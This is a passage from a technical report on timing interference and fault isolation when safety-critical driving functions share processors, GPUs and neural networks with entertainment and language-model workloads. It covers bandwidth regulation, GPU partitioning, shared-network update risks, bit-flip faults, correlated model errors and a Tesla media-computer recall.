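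ROSGuard runs a control program on its own core, which receives regular counts of how much data the non-critical programs request from the shared cache. When a program exceeds its budget, the control program sends it a message. A high-priority thread inside the non-critical program then takes over that program's core and idles until the next budget period. In most tests, ROSGuard took a count every 1 ms and renewed the budgets every 5 ms.

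Each count took about 15 µs. Counting once per millisecond, together with the messages, slowed a non-critical program by 5.9%. The program stopped less than 200 µs after a count showed an excess, or less than 100 µs if the control program read the counters itself. Critical programs ran almost as fast as they did alone. The non-critical programs slowed down considerably with limits below about 10% of the available bandwidth.

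Because of the reaction time, a program that exceeds its limit just after a count can continue for up to 1.2 ms. The most demanding benchmark moved about 26,000 MB per second, so it could transfer about 31 MB in that time, roughly 15 times the capacity of the shared cache. Task B, with a period of 25 ms, could probably tolerate one such burst, but a control loop that runs every millisecond could not. Altonaga Puente and colleagues intend ROSGuard for applications with looser timing requirements.

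ROSGuard would also be hard to use as evidence of freedom from interference. The software that enforces its limits includes Linux and ROS 2, which would have to meet the highest ASIL among the programs they separate. The thread that stops a non-critical program runs inside that program, so a fault in the program could disable the limit. ROSGuard is better suited to keeping functions of similar importance from slowing each other down.

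### What aviation authorities ask for

In 2014, an international group of aviation certification officials published a position paper on multicore processors, revised in 2016 as CAST-32A. It uses the term "interference channel" for any shared resource through which software on one core can affect the timing of software on another. Microchip's *Supporting Certified Avionics in the Multicore Era* summarizes the paper's requirements for applicants, who must identify these channels and bound and reduce their effects.

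CAST-32A was only informational. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced it with official guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the US Federal Aviation Administration followed with the almost identical *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), known as AC 20-193. Neither is mandatory, but if a manufacturer chooses another method, EASA has to approve it and the method must ensure an equivalent level of safety.

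One objective, MCP_Resource_Usage_3, covers interference directly. In CAST-32A, it applied only to software at the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels. Wind River (2024), which sells operating systems for aircraft, divides the work into identifying interference channels, reducing their effects and verifying that the measures work. Engineers typically verify the measures by timing the critical software while other programs, such as the write loops on the Raspberry Pi, put as much load as possible on one shared resource.

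The first step is the hardest, because a manufacturer can only test channels it knows about. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for such tests, says that applicants must consider all channels, including undocumented ones that they must discover themselves. For example, the size of the translation cache in the ZCU104's IOMMU was not public, so Costa and colleagues had to work it out by experiment before they could test for contention.

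### The rules for cars

Carmakers face a similar but less specific requirement. ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference, which includes timing, and Altonaga Puente and colleagues describe this freedom as a prerequisite for qualifying a mixed-criticality system. A video player that overwrites the wheel speed violates the requirement, and so does one that makes the brake program miss its deadline by competing for the memory controller.

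However, the standard has no equivalent of the aviation objective. Its list of causes of timing interference covers how programs run and wait for each other, but not full writeback buffers or a shared translation cache. An engineer who worked only from that list could overlook the channels with the largest measured effects.

ISO 26262 also does not require freedom from interference between two programs of the same safety level, although each must still meet its own deadlines. The aviation guidance covers every channel through which another program could affect critical software, whatever that program's level. A carmaker could voluntarily adopt the aviation procedure, which would provide much of the timing evidence that ISO 26262 requires for a chip that runs both brakes and entertainment. The carmaker would have to repeat the measurements when an over-the-air update changed how heavily a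 program uses memory, unless hardware limits kept the new version within the old bounds.

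## Learned models on a shared GPU

Suppose task B, the obstacle check, uses a neural network on a GPU that also runs the car's voice assistant. The two models compete for the GPU's arithmetic circuits. If the chip has unified memory, where the GPU and the processor cores use one physical memory, the assistant's memory traffic also slows programs on the cores, and MemGuard does not limit that traffic.

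### Ways to divide a GPU

A GPU consists of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), blocks of circuits that each perform many calculations at once. A neural network runs as a sequence of small GPU programs called kernels, which spread their work over the available SMs. By default, the GPU runs kernels from one process at a time, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Using Green Context in CUDA on Jetson Devices with Ampere Architecture*. A small network may therefore leave most of the SMs idle during its turn.

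NVIDIA offers three alternatives, which Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared:

- **Multi-Process Service (MPS)** combines several processes so that their kernels can run side by side when enough SMs are free. It guarantees no process a share of the SMs or of the memory bandwidth.
- **Green Contexts** restrict each process to a set number of SMs. On NVIDIA's Orin chips, a share has at least four SMs and grows in steps of two. Memory and the connections to it remain shared.
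- **Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** divides the hardware itself. On data-center GPUs, NVIDIA says, each of up to seven instances has its own memory, cache and compute cores. Engineers cannot resize an instance once they have created it.

All three leave the chip's power supply and cooling shared.

### Two image networks on one GPU

Martín and colleagues tested six image-recognition networks. They first measured the highest rate at which each network could process images alone without a late result. The medium-sized network ViT-B/16 processed 95 images per second on a whole A100, a data-center GPU, which gave it 10.5 ms per image. On a MIG partition with three of the A100's seven clusters of SMs, it processed 76 per second, or 13.2 ms per image. The researchers then ran two copies of the same network, keeping one at its highest rate while gradually speeding up the other, and counted how often the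 first missed its deadline.

On the A100, the medium-sized network missed the most deadlines when the copies took turns, missed fewer with MPS, and missed almost none with MIG. Large networks missed deadlines under MIG once the second copy ran fast enough, so even separate hardware partitions did not isolate them completely. Small networks missed few deadlines with any method because they left much of the GPU unused.

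The Orin Nano, a small board with eight SMs, does not support MIG. The researchers gave each copy a Green Context with four SMs, but networks of all sizes still missed deadlines. With both copies running, the board drew nearly 20 watts, the most it supports, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly fell to about half its maximum.

Martín and colleagues tested whether power was the cause by moving to the larger Orin AGX, which can draw 50 watts. They again gave each copy four SMs and fixed the clock at 1.02 GHz, the fastest the Orin Nano can run. Missed deadlines fell sharply, and Green Contexts isolated the copies almost as well as MIG had on the A100. Power probably explains most of the improvement, although the AGX also has more memory bandwidth. The result may not extend to language models, which load the shared memory much more heavily than these networks.

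### Power and heat

When a chip reaches its power or temperature limit, it lowers its clock speed, which can slow every partition at once. Suppose task B's network takes 7 ms at full speed. If its running time depends only on clock speed, it takes 14 ms at half speed, which leaves 1 ms of the cautious 15 ms budget for all other delays. Two networks that check each other on the same GPU would also run late together. A dependent failure analysis therefore has to list the power limit and the cooling system as possible common causes.

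Engineers can fix the clock at a speed the computer can sustain with every partition busy. This gives up some performance, as in the AGX test, where the GPU could have run at 1.3 GHz. The cooling must also handle the hottest conditions the car will operate in. An overheating processor has already led to a recall.

### A language model next to control tasks

*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured how a language model affects programs that do not use the GPU. They used a DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop computer whose 20 processor cores and 48 SMs share 128 GB of memory. The cores ran typical robot tasks, such as mapping nearby obstacles from laser scans and calculating distances from two camera images.

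A language model reads nearly all its weights from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. Qwen3-8B reads about 15.2 GB per token, while each robot task moves at most 1.6 GB per run. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when they ran alongside the model as they did without it. On a server whose H200 GPU has its own memory, the tasks did not slow down in the same test.

Further measurements support the conclusion that the tasks were waiting for main memory. With heavy GPU traffic, the average time for one memory read rose from 126 to 284 ns, but the share of reads that missed the cache hardly changed. Cache partitioning would therefore have helped little. A program that could read 30 GB per second when running alone read 6.6 GB per second alongside the language model, although about 50 GB per second of the memory's peak bandwidth remained unused.

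Using Green Contexts to limit the language model to eight of the GPU's 48 SMs barely helped the robot tasks, probably because even a few SMs can issue enough memory requests to crowd out those from the processor cores. Green Contexts alone would therefore not protect a brake program on a processor core from a language model on the GPU.

Another possible remedy is to pause the model whenever a control task starts, but standard software can pause it only between tokens, and one token takes 69 to 74 ms. The control tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms, so a task that starts just after the model begins a token may miss its deadline before the model pauses. The delay is longer for a vision-language model, which answers questions about camera images, because processing one image takes 285 ms.

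### A budget in gigabytes

Ripple, the scheduler that Zhang and Ma built, can pause a language model partway through a token. The model processes each token in a series of layers, and Qwen3-8B has 36 of them. Each layer reads about 0.386 GB, mostly weights, so the scheduler can calculate a layer's memory traffic in advance. It cannot measure the traffic directly because the DGX Spark has no counters that report it.

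The scheduler also estimates how sensitive each control task is to that traffic. It compares the completion times of past jobs with the amount of data the GPU moved while they ran, and fits a line:

completion time = a + κ · C

Here a is the job's duration without interference, C is the GPU's traffic in gigabytes and κ is the delay per gigabyte. If the job's deadline is D, the GPU may move

A = (D − a) / κ

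gigabytes while the job runs. In practice, Ripple uses cautious estimates of a and κ.

Suppose an obstacle-mapping job takes 40 ms without interference, has a deadline of 60 ms and is delayed by 2.5 ms for every gigabyte the GPU moves for other work. A language model reading 210 GB per second would lengthen the job to about 84 ms. Ripple would limit the model to reading (60 − 40) / 2.5 = 8 GB while the job runs, enough for 20 layers. The job would then finish after about 59 ms, and the model could process the other 16 layers afterwards.

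The scheduler releases the allowance gradually so that the model cannot use it all at the start. If several control jobs are running, the one with the smallest remaining budget sets the limit. When none is running, the model can use the memory freely.

Zhang and Ma aimed for each control task to miss at most 2% of its deadlines and for the vision-language model to miss none. They tested four combinations of tasks and models with seven deadline settings each, and Ripple met these targets in all 28 cases. The table shows one combination, in which most deadlines were 1.5 times the task's 99th-percentile completion time without GPU load.

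| Method | Language model's speed (tokens per second) | Deadlines missed by the worst control task |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 9.55 | 99.7% |
| Pause at the end of a token | 8.03 | 84.2% |
| Block the GPU during control jobs (SiGAMMA) | 6.16 | 21.5% |
| Ripple | 7.00 | 0.8% |

Ripple reduced the language model's speed by about a quarter, and by more than half when deadlines were only 10% longer than the undisturbed time. Part of Ripple's advantage comes from adapting to new conditions. When Zhang and Ma added other memory-heavy programs on the cores, one task missed at most 1.0% of its deadlines on average, compared with 60% or more without adaptation.

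A 2% limit on missed deadlines would be far too loose for brakes, since a task that runs ten times a second could miss 720 deadlines in an hour and still meet it. In two one-hour tests, the worst task missed about 0.7%, or some 260 deadlines. A robot can often use the previous obstacle map for another tenth of a second, but Ripple works towards a statistical target and sets no worst-case bound on how late a job can be.

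It also controls only models that go through its software, one request at a time. When Zhang and Ma copied data on the GPU for three seconds outside that software, the control tasks missed 3.2% to 3.7% of their deadlines over the 100-second tests, and the vision-language model missed 4 of 40. Allowances took up to 24 seconds to recover. In a car, any app that could use the GPU directly could cause the same failure. The system would also be hard to certify, because the code that enforces the budgets includes more than 16,000 lines of Python and the inference software they attached it to.

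### Correct outputs that arrive late

A neural network can give the right answer after its deadline, so accuracy tests do not detect the fault. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, demonstrated this on an Orin Nano Super board. An image-recognition network had to finish within 100 ms, a deadline chosen to represent a medical device that runs ten cycles per second.

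When the network ran on the processor cores, its average time rose from 14.5 ms on an idle board to 104 ms under a combination of computation, memory use, Bluetooth traffic and disk writes. The slowest 1% of runs took at least 165 ms. Swami found no case in which the probability the network gave to any image category changed by more than 0.05. The average can also be misleading, since at a processor load of only 25% it was 33.4 ms, but the slowest 1% of runs took at least 111 ms.

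A version of the network on the GPU stayed at about 10.6 ms throughout. Swami acknowledges that hardware isolation cannot explain the whole difference, because the two versions ran on different software and at different numerical precision (16-bit on the GPU, 32-bit on the cores). The GPU measurements also included image preparation, which the measurements on the cores left out. These differences don't affect the sevenfold slowdown on the cores, since Swami compared the same software with and without load. But the load programs were competing for those cores, so a carmaker that reserved cores for the network could probably avoid much of the delay.

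The GPU version stayed steady even with four other networks on the same GPU, whereas Martín and colleagues saw missed deadlines with only two on an Orin Nano. The workload probably explains the difference. Both studies used a small network called MobileNetV2, but Swami ran it ten times a second and Martín and colleagues ran it up to 134 times a second. A GPU that is idle most of the time has spare time to finish its work despite interference that would make a busy GPU miss deadlines.

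### Running time that depends on the input

Image-recognition networks such as MobileNetV2 perform the same calculations for every picture, so their running time varies mainly with the state of the hardware. Other models do more work for some inputs than for others.

An object detector often proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects and compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. With 100 boxes there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Software that tracks objects or predicts their paths also does more work when there are more of them. The obstacle check may therefore be slowest at a crowded crossing, where a late result is most dangerous. Limiting the number of boxes caps the work, but the software may then discard a real pedestrian in a crowd, which is a functional insufficiency of the kind that ISO 21448 covers.

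For language models, the length of the text matters most. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent.xpu*, give the total time for a text of n tokens as

time to first token + (n − 1) · time per further token.

On the DGX Spark, Qwen3-8B took about 77 ms to produce the first token after a short prompt and about 70 ms for each one after that. At that rate, a 10-token answer would take about 0.7 seconds and a 200-token answer about 14 seconds. Long prompts add to this time. Zhang and Ma found that processing a 37-token prompt required reading the model's weights about once, while a 16,384-token prompt required the equivalent of 18.9 reads.

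A model stops generating when it produces an end marker, and engineers cannot predict when that will happen. They can calculate a worst case only if they limit the length of the input and output, and even then it may be far longer than the usual time. If a model normally writes 10 tokens but may write 200, a schedule that always reserves the 14 seconds needed for 200 tokens will usually leave about 95% of that time unused. Vestal's two budgets would let other tasks use that time, but the critical answer could still take 14 seconds.

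This would be a serious problem for a driving model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path. Designers could fix the number of tokens per decision, or have a simpler program take over when time runs out. To bound the decision time, they would still have to multiply the number of tokens by the longest time per token under contention, which is hard to establish. Moving the model to another accelerator on the same chip may not help. On an Intel laptop chip, Wei and colleagues found that the memory-heavy operations typical of token generation slowed down when the GPU and a separate neural-network accelerator ran at the same time.

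The longest execution time measured on quiet roads does not predict how long a model will take at a crowded crossing, so engineers have to test it with inputs that maximize its computation, alongside programs that maximize interference.

### What current chips offer

NVIDIA's Thor comes in a robotics version, Jetson Thor, and an automotive version, DRIVE AGX Thor. Jetson Thor has the same amount of unified memory and the same rated bandwidth as the DGX Spark, according to Zhang and Ma, so a language model on it may well cause similar interference.

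Jetson Thor gained MIG in June 2026. MIG can split the GPU into a partition with 12 SMs for graphics and general AI and one with eight for control or safety-critical work. NVIDIA's *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency* says each partition gets its own computing power, cache and memory bandwidth, but includes no measurements of interference. A table in NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)* lists the memory of every partition as 0.00 GiB, probably because they all use the chip's unified memory. In the data-center version of MIG, each partition has its own memory. NVIDIA's bandwidth guarantee also applies only between GPU partitions, so it does not cover a brake program running on the processor cores.

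In *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, an early user reported that new programs on the small GPU partition hung if a language model was already running on the large one. The small partition then stayed unusable, even with the GPU idle, until the user deleted and recreated the partitions. NVIDIA's support staff could not reproduce the hang, but they ran a different program on the large partition. One report does not establish a general defect, but if confirmed, this would be a clear case of interference, because a busy entertainment partition could prevent a safety function from restarting.

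For the automotive version, NVIDIA's *GPU Configuration* describes a different method and does not mention MIG. Engineers assign each virtual machine (an operating system running under the hypervisor) certain GPU engines and time slices on them. If several virtual machines use the GPU, the engineers must enable a scheduler. An entertainment system then cannot occupy the GPU indefinitely, but its memory traffic can still slow the processor cores during its time slice. The default engine timeout is 500 ms. If a stuck program held up a driving function for that long, a car at 90 km/h would travel 12.5 meters during the delay.

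An older NVIDIA guide to the automotive platform gives a formula for calculating worst-case delays on a time-sliced GPU. The sum includes the slices of other high-priority programs, one slice of a low-priority program, the time allowed for switching and a possible reset. It can bound the wait for the GPU, but it does not account for how much longer a network takes to run when other parts of the chip are using the memory.

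Imagination Technologies, which designs GPUs for other chipmakers, gives each virtual machine its own hardware lane into the GPU. The company says this ensures isolation and lets the instrument cluster take priority over media playback. These are a seller's claims, and a separate lane into the GPU does not necessarily mean a separate path to memory.

NVIDIA also supports sharing a GPU within a single virtual machine. NVIDIA (2025) lists high, medium and low GPU priorities, along with a way to measure memory bandwidth, which the DGX Spark lacks. In August 2026, NVIDIA promoted this approach for running automated driving, the instrument cluster and infotainment together, and said applications can keep running after a GPU fault without a reboot. The same software release included tools for running language models on the chip.

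If a carmaker put all these functions in one virtual machine, the hypervisor would no longer isolate them from each other. Their separation would depend on the guest operating system, the GPU driver and the GPU's scheduler, all of which would have to meet the highest ASIL among the functions.

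## One network serving several functions

A hypervisor can separate two programs, but not two functions that one neural network computes from the same intermediate results. If lane keeping and the obstacle check share a network in one partition, an error inside that network can affect steering and braking together, even if it has all the memory and processor time it needs. ISO 26262 therefore requires the whole network, by default, to meet the strictest safety level among its functions.

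### Separate, shared and end-to-end networks

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, called features, which respond to patterns such as edges, wheels or painted lines. The last layers turn the features into an answer. Designers can share this work between functions to different degrees:

- **Separate networks.** Each function has its own network and its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
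- **A shared feature extractor.** One large network computes the features, and several small networks, called heads, turn them into different answers. The network that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-PPAD*, describe finds vehicles, the drivable area and lane lines in this way.
- **An end-to-end network.** One network turns camera images into a planned path or control commands. Vision-language-action models also process language, and some write out their reasoning before they choose a path.

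Cockpit and driving functions can also share a network. *MMTL-UniAD* (2025) presents one that recognizes the driver's emotions and behaviour as well as the traffic situation and the vehicle's movements.

Suppose a car uses separate networks to detect lanes and obstacles, and a strip of tar on a wet road activates the lane network's feature for a painted line. The lane network reports a bend that isn't there, and the car starts to steer. The obstacle network can still detect the vehicle ahead correctly because it has its own features.

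A shared extractor passes the false line to every head. The lane head outputs a bend, and the drivable-area head may shift its estimate of the road edge to match. If the obstacle head uses lane lines to determine which vehicles are in the way, it may also classify the car ahead as outside the vehicle's path.

In an end-to-end network, the error has more routes to the output. *UncAD* (2025) gives the usual sequence of calculations:

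1. The network computes scene features from the camera images.
2. It computes map features from the scene features.
3. It predicts how other vehicles will move from the scene and map features.
4. It plans the car's own path from all of these.

The false line can affect the path directly, through the map, through the predictions, or through the map and then the predictions. The network may also predict that the car ahead will follow the false bend. A check that compares the map with the predictions would then find that they agree.

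*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports that changing single features in a simple one-camera network predictably shifted the planned path, including its sideways position, curvature and braking. Engineers may be able to use such changes for repairs. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) describes how to switch off a misleading feature without retraining. However, this turns the feature off in every scene, so any function that relied on it for good reasons loses it too.

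The written reasoning of a vision-language-action model is a weak check on its driving. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested such models with corrupted text, which a car's speech recognition could produce, and found that the planned path sometimes changed greatly while the reasoning hardly changed. An error in the voice interface could therefore affect the steering without clearly showing up in the written reasoning.

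### The case for sharing

Sharing one network among tasks saves much computation. Wang and colleagues' network performs its three tasks at 32.6 images per second on a desktop GPU, just above the 30 per second that most cameras deliver. Three separate networks of similar size would run at roughly a third of that rate and compete for the GPU and its memory.

Removing intermediate results saves more time. UniAD, an influential end-to-end network, produces detections, maps and motion forecasts as intermediate results, and producing them takes 71.8% of its running time. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents a network that skips these results and takes 138 ms per run, compared with 465 ms for UniAD. But without them, engineers can't use them to check the planned path.

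A second argument for using one network is that separate networks lose information and pass on errors when one hands its results to another. A list of obstacles might include a pedestrian's position and speed but omit that she is looking at her phone. *MOJITO* (2026) argues that a separate planner receives only a compressed summary and cannot go back to the sensor data for details. According to *UniTeD* (2026), a planner that depends on fixed perception results inherits their errors, whereas joint processing lets perception and planning correct each other.

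Finally, training a network on related tasks together can improve its results. Wang and colleagues found that training one network on both drivable areas and lane lines gave slightly better results than training a separate network for each. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that extra mapping tasks can make shared features more robust when objects are partly hidden.

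Designers can keep some of both advantages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a network trained end to end can still output lane layouts, occupied space or candidate paths. Engineers can check these outputs, but the false line would affect all of them if they came from the same features.

### How training one task harms another

During training, software calculates how each weight affects a task's error. The result, called the gradient, points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so the software moves the weights a small step the other way. If engineers take a step of size η to improve obstacle detection, the lane error changes by about

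ΔL(lane) ≈ −η · (g(lane) · g(obstacle))

where each g is a task's gradient for the shared weights. The product in brackets is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, and both tasks then improve. When the gradients conflict, the product is negative and the lane error grows. Researchers call a resulting loss of accuracy negative transfer.

Wang and colleagues found many conflicting gradients in a plain shared network. Adding small task-specific modules, called adapters, reduced the conflicts. The table compares the results, in percent, after training on 10,000 images.

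| Design | Vehicle detection (average precision) | Drivable area (overlap with correct area) | Lane lines (share of pixels found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network for each task | 77.5 | 91.0 | 85.3 |
| Plain shared network | 76.9 | 91.0 | 83.6 |
| Shared network with adapters | 78.3 | 91.3 | 84.1 |

With adapters, sharing improved two tasks, but lane detection remained worse than in a separate network. The losses are small, and a carmaker might accept them to save computation. *DualAD* (2024) also reports slightly worse perception after training end to end for planning, and it points to the same effect in UniAD.

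In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) looked for conflict between tasks in a network's weights. They trained separate copies of a small robot-navigation network to predict how people move and to plan the robot's path, then compared which weights changed most. When they selected the top 10% for each task, 8.35% of all selected weights belonged to both tasks. At 50%, the overlap was 39.25%. Random selection would give about 5% and 33%, so most of the rise comes from selecting more weights. Better evidence of conflict is that when they combined both sets of changes in one network, it performed clearly worse on each task than the copy trained for that task alone.

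### What an update can break

Retraining a shared feature extractor can change every function that uses it, whereas retraining a separate lane network leaves the obstacle network's weights the same.

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Both choose a path from data about surrounding objects, not from camera images. The researchers updated each planner on seven groups of recorded scenes in sequence and tested it in 56 simulated scenarios. Before the updates, PlanTF passed 32 scenarios and Diffusion Planner passed 48. The table shows how many passes each planner had lost and gained after all seven updates.

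| Update method | PlanTF: lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain all weights | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Train only small added modules | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Same, with stored examples from earlier groups | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

When modules were added to Diffusion Planner, most of the drop in performance came from one group of scenes labelled "stationary". The damage followed that group when the researchers changed the order of the groups, and a later update could largely undo it. Li and colleagues caution that their training method may have contributed. Stored examples prevented most of the damage but did not produce a better planner. In a larger test of 630 scenarios, every updated version tested scored below the original.

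Vision-language-action models can also lose abilities when trained further. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that too much additional training cut a driving model's success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%, and attributes the drop to forgetting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a driving model that overlooked obstacles after fine-tuning eroded its earlier knowledge.

Average scores can hide such losses. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If an update fixes seven cases out of 100 and breaks five others, the average rises by two points, but the negative flip rate is 5%. In Li and colleagues' main test, a PlanTF update changed the result in 26–29% of scenarios outside the group used for training, but the overall pass rate changed by at most six percentage points. Some of the changed results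 were due to chance, since two training runs with the same method could differ on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

The evidence for an update to a shared network therefore has to include more than a better average:

- **Tests of every function that uses the changed weights.** The simulator should let the car's actions affect what happens next. Tests that only compared planned paths with recorded ones would have approved six of 12 updated PlanTF versions, and all six drove worse than the original in simulation.
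- **A case-by-case comparison with the version already in cars.** Engineers should count negative flips and repeat the training to see how many arise by chance.
- **Scenes that no update trains on.** These can reveal damage outside the groups that engineers are trying to improve or preserve.
- **Enough scenarios.** Even if an update broke none of 630 randomly chosen scenarios, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it breaks fewer than about one in 210.

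Engineers can avoid much of this work by freezing the extractor and retraining a single head. This leaves the other heads' calculations unchanged, but the retrained head can use only what the old features already capture. Freezing the original weights did not isolate the scenarios from one another in Li and colleagues' tests, because every scenario passed through the same added modules.

### Corrupted weights

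A network's weights stay in memory while it runs, so a corrupted weight can affect every image until the computer reloads that weight. If the weight is in a shared extractor, it can also affect every head.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested this on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Its network has several heads, which estimate the lane, the vehicle ahead and the car's own path. The researchers changed two bits in the weights during simulated drives of up to a minute. They chose two because standard error-correcting memory can repair one wrong bit but only detect two.

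| Changed bits | Drives with unsafe following distance | Drives with lane departure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| Two at random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Two chosen for the greatest effect | 42.25% | 76% |

The chosen bits caused collisions in 85.5% of 400 drives. Their effects also spread between functions. Bits chosen to make the car accelerate led to lane departures in 32.5% of drives, and bits chosen to make it steer left led to unsafe following distances in 33.75%. Some of this spread may have happened outside the network, because a car that speeds up in a bend can leave its lane even if the lane estimate is correct.

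*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in models that control robot arms. Flipping three chosen bits cut one model's success rate from 88% to zero, while flipping 300 random bits left it at 80%. Models that generate movements in several steps failed only after about 100 to 300 chosen flips. The sensitive weights were concentrated in a few layers. Protecting 3.1% of one model's weights kept its success rate at 60% despite 100 chosen flips in the unprotected weights.

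These results suggest that random memory errors are rarely dangerous, but deliberate ones can be severe. However, random bit changes do not represent all hardware faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits, which produced zeros and invalid numbers as well as changed bits. When bits changed, usually more than one did. Because weights stay constant between updates, a computer can detect corrupted ones by checking them against a stored checksum. This check would not detect errors in calculations that use correct weights.

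### Whether different networks fail independently

A carmaker could respond to all these problems by running several networks and comparing their outputs. Separate weights prevent a corrupted weight in one network from changing another, but it is harder to determine whether different networks make the same mistakes on the same scenes.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one network on camera images and another on data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each network found. The last column is the product of the two miss rates, calculated from their results.

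| Distance | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Adding the second network reduces misses at every distance, but by less than it would if the two networks' misses were independent. Within 10 meters, both networks miss the same object nearly 1.8 times as often as they would by chance. Small or hidden objects are probably hard for both. The miss rates are measured at single moments and include many objects that pose no danger, so they do not show how often a car would fail to brake.

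Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared networks that all used camera images from a driving simulator. One network made errors on 19.4% of objects, counting both missed and false detections. Two independent networks with that error rate would share errors on 3.8%. The measured figures were higher:

| Combination | Errors common to all |
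|---|---|
| Two networks from the same family (YOLO) | 14.5% |
| Two different designs (YOLO and RT-DETR) | 9.6% |
| Three different designs | 6.8% |
| Five different designs | 4.4% |
| One network with five camera positions | 9.7% |

Using different network designs helped more than using different camera positions. But these figures hold only if the car always picks the right answer when the networks disagree. If it brakes whenever any network reports an obstacle, it will brake for more false obstacles. Waiting for all of them to agree will make it miss more real ones. With five designs, all the networks were right on only 62.8% of objects.

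Language models also share errors, which matters for vision-language-action models built on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a second model exposed only a third to two-fifths of the better model's mistakes.

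Programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 48 programs from one specification and ran each on a million test inputs. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times, about a third as often. If the errors had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

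Diversity also fails when the error arises before the networks receive their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of wrong calibration, which can shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that engineers can often remove common causes of hardware and software faults but can only reduce shared weaknesses in perception, for instance by using different kinds of sensor.

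A carmaker that wants to split an ASIL D requirement between two networks therefore has to measure how often they fail together, rather than multiply their separate error rates. It must test both networks on the same scenes, with the rule the car will use to combine their outputs, and repeat the test after retraining either one. The available studies do not show how much different training data alone would help, because neither comparison of object-detection networks varied the data separately from the design or the sensor.

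## What recalls and field failures show

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describing the fault, its effects and the remedy. Several recent reports show how a single fault in a computer that runs multiple functions disabled several of them in cars on the road.

### Worn memory in Tesla's media computer

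In 2021, Tesla recalled 134,951 Model S and Model X cars because the flash memory in their media computer, which ran the central touchscreen, wore out. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-035* (2021) gives the limit of this 8-gigabyte memory as 3,000 cycles of writing and erasing. At 1.4 cycles a day, which Tesla considered reasonable average use, the memory lasts a little under six years.

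When the memory wore out, the touchscreen could go blank. Drivers then lost the rearview camera image and the windshield defrosting controls. They could also lose the turn signal sound and alerts from Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's report also lists the exterior turn signals among the functions that could be lost. Acceleration, braking and steering kept working.

All the lost functions depended on the same flash memory. Tesla told the regulator in a letter, *NHTSA Engineering Analysis 20-003* (2021), that the rate of wear depended heavily on how much people used the screen. Ordinary use of the touchscreen could therefore wear out memory that the camera display also needed. Memory partitions would not have prevented this, because they control where a program may write but not how often.

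NHTSA (2021) found that by July 2020 the media computer had failed in 14.2% to 17.3% of Model S cars from model years 2012 to 2015, and in 1.9% to 4.1% of the later cars. Tesla confirmed that all of these computers would eventually fail. NHTSA asked for a recall, arguing that five or six years was too short a life for a part that provides safety functions, since the average car on American roads was about 12 years old. Tesla replied that this was not a defect because the memory met an industry standard and carmakers could not be expected to make complex electronics last as long as the car.

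In 2020, Tesla sent out software updates that kept the camera image, exterior lights and chimes working after the memory wore out. The updates also made the car switch on the defroster automatically at the next drive if the driver could no longer set it. These functions therefore didn't need the worn memory once Tesla had changed the software. NHTSA tentatively considered the updates insufficient, and Tesla agreed to replace the circuit board that held the memory. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) listed 15,949 incidents but no crashes or injuries when the agency closed its investigation.

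### Heat from fast charging

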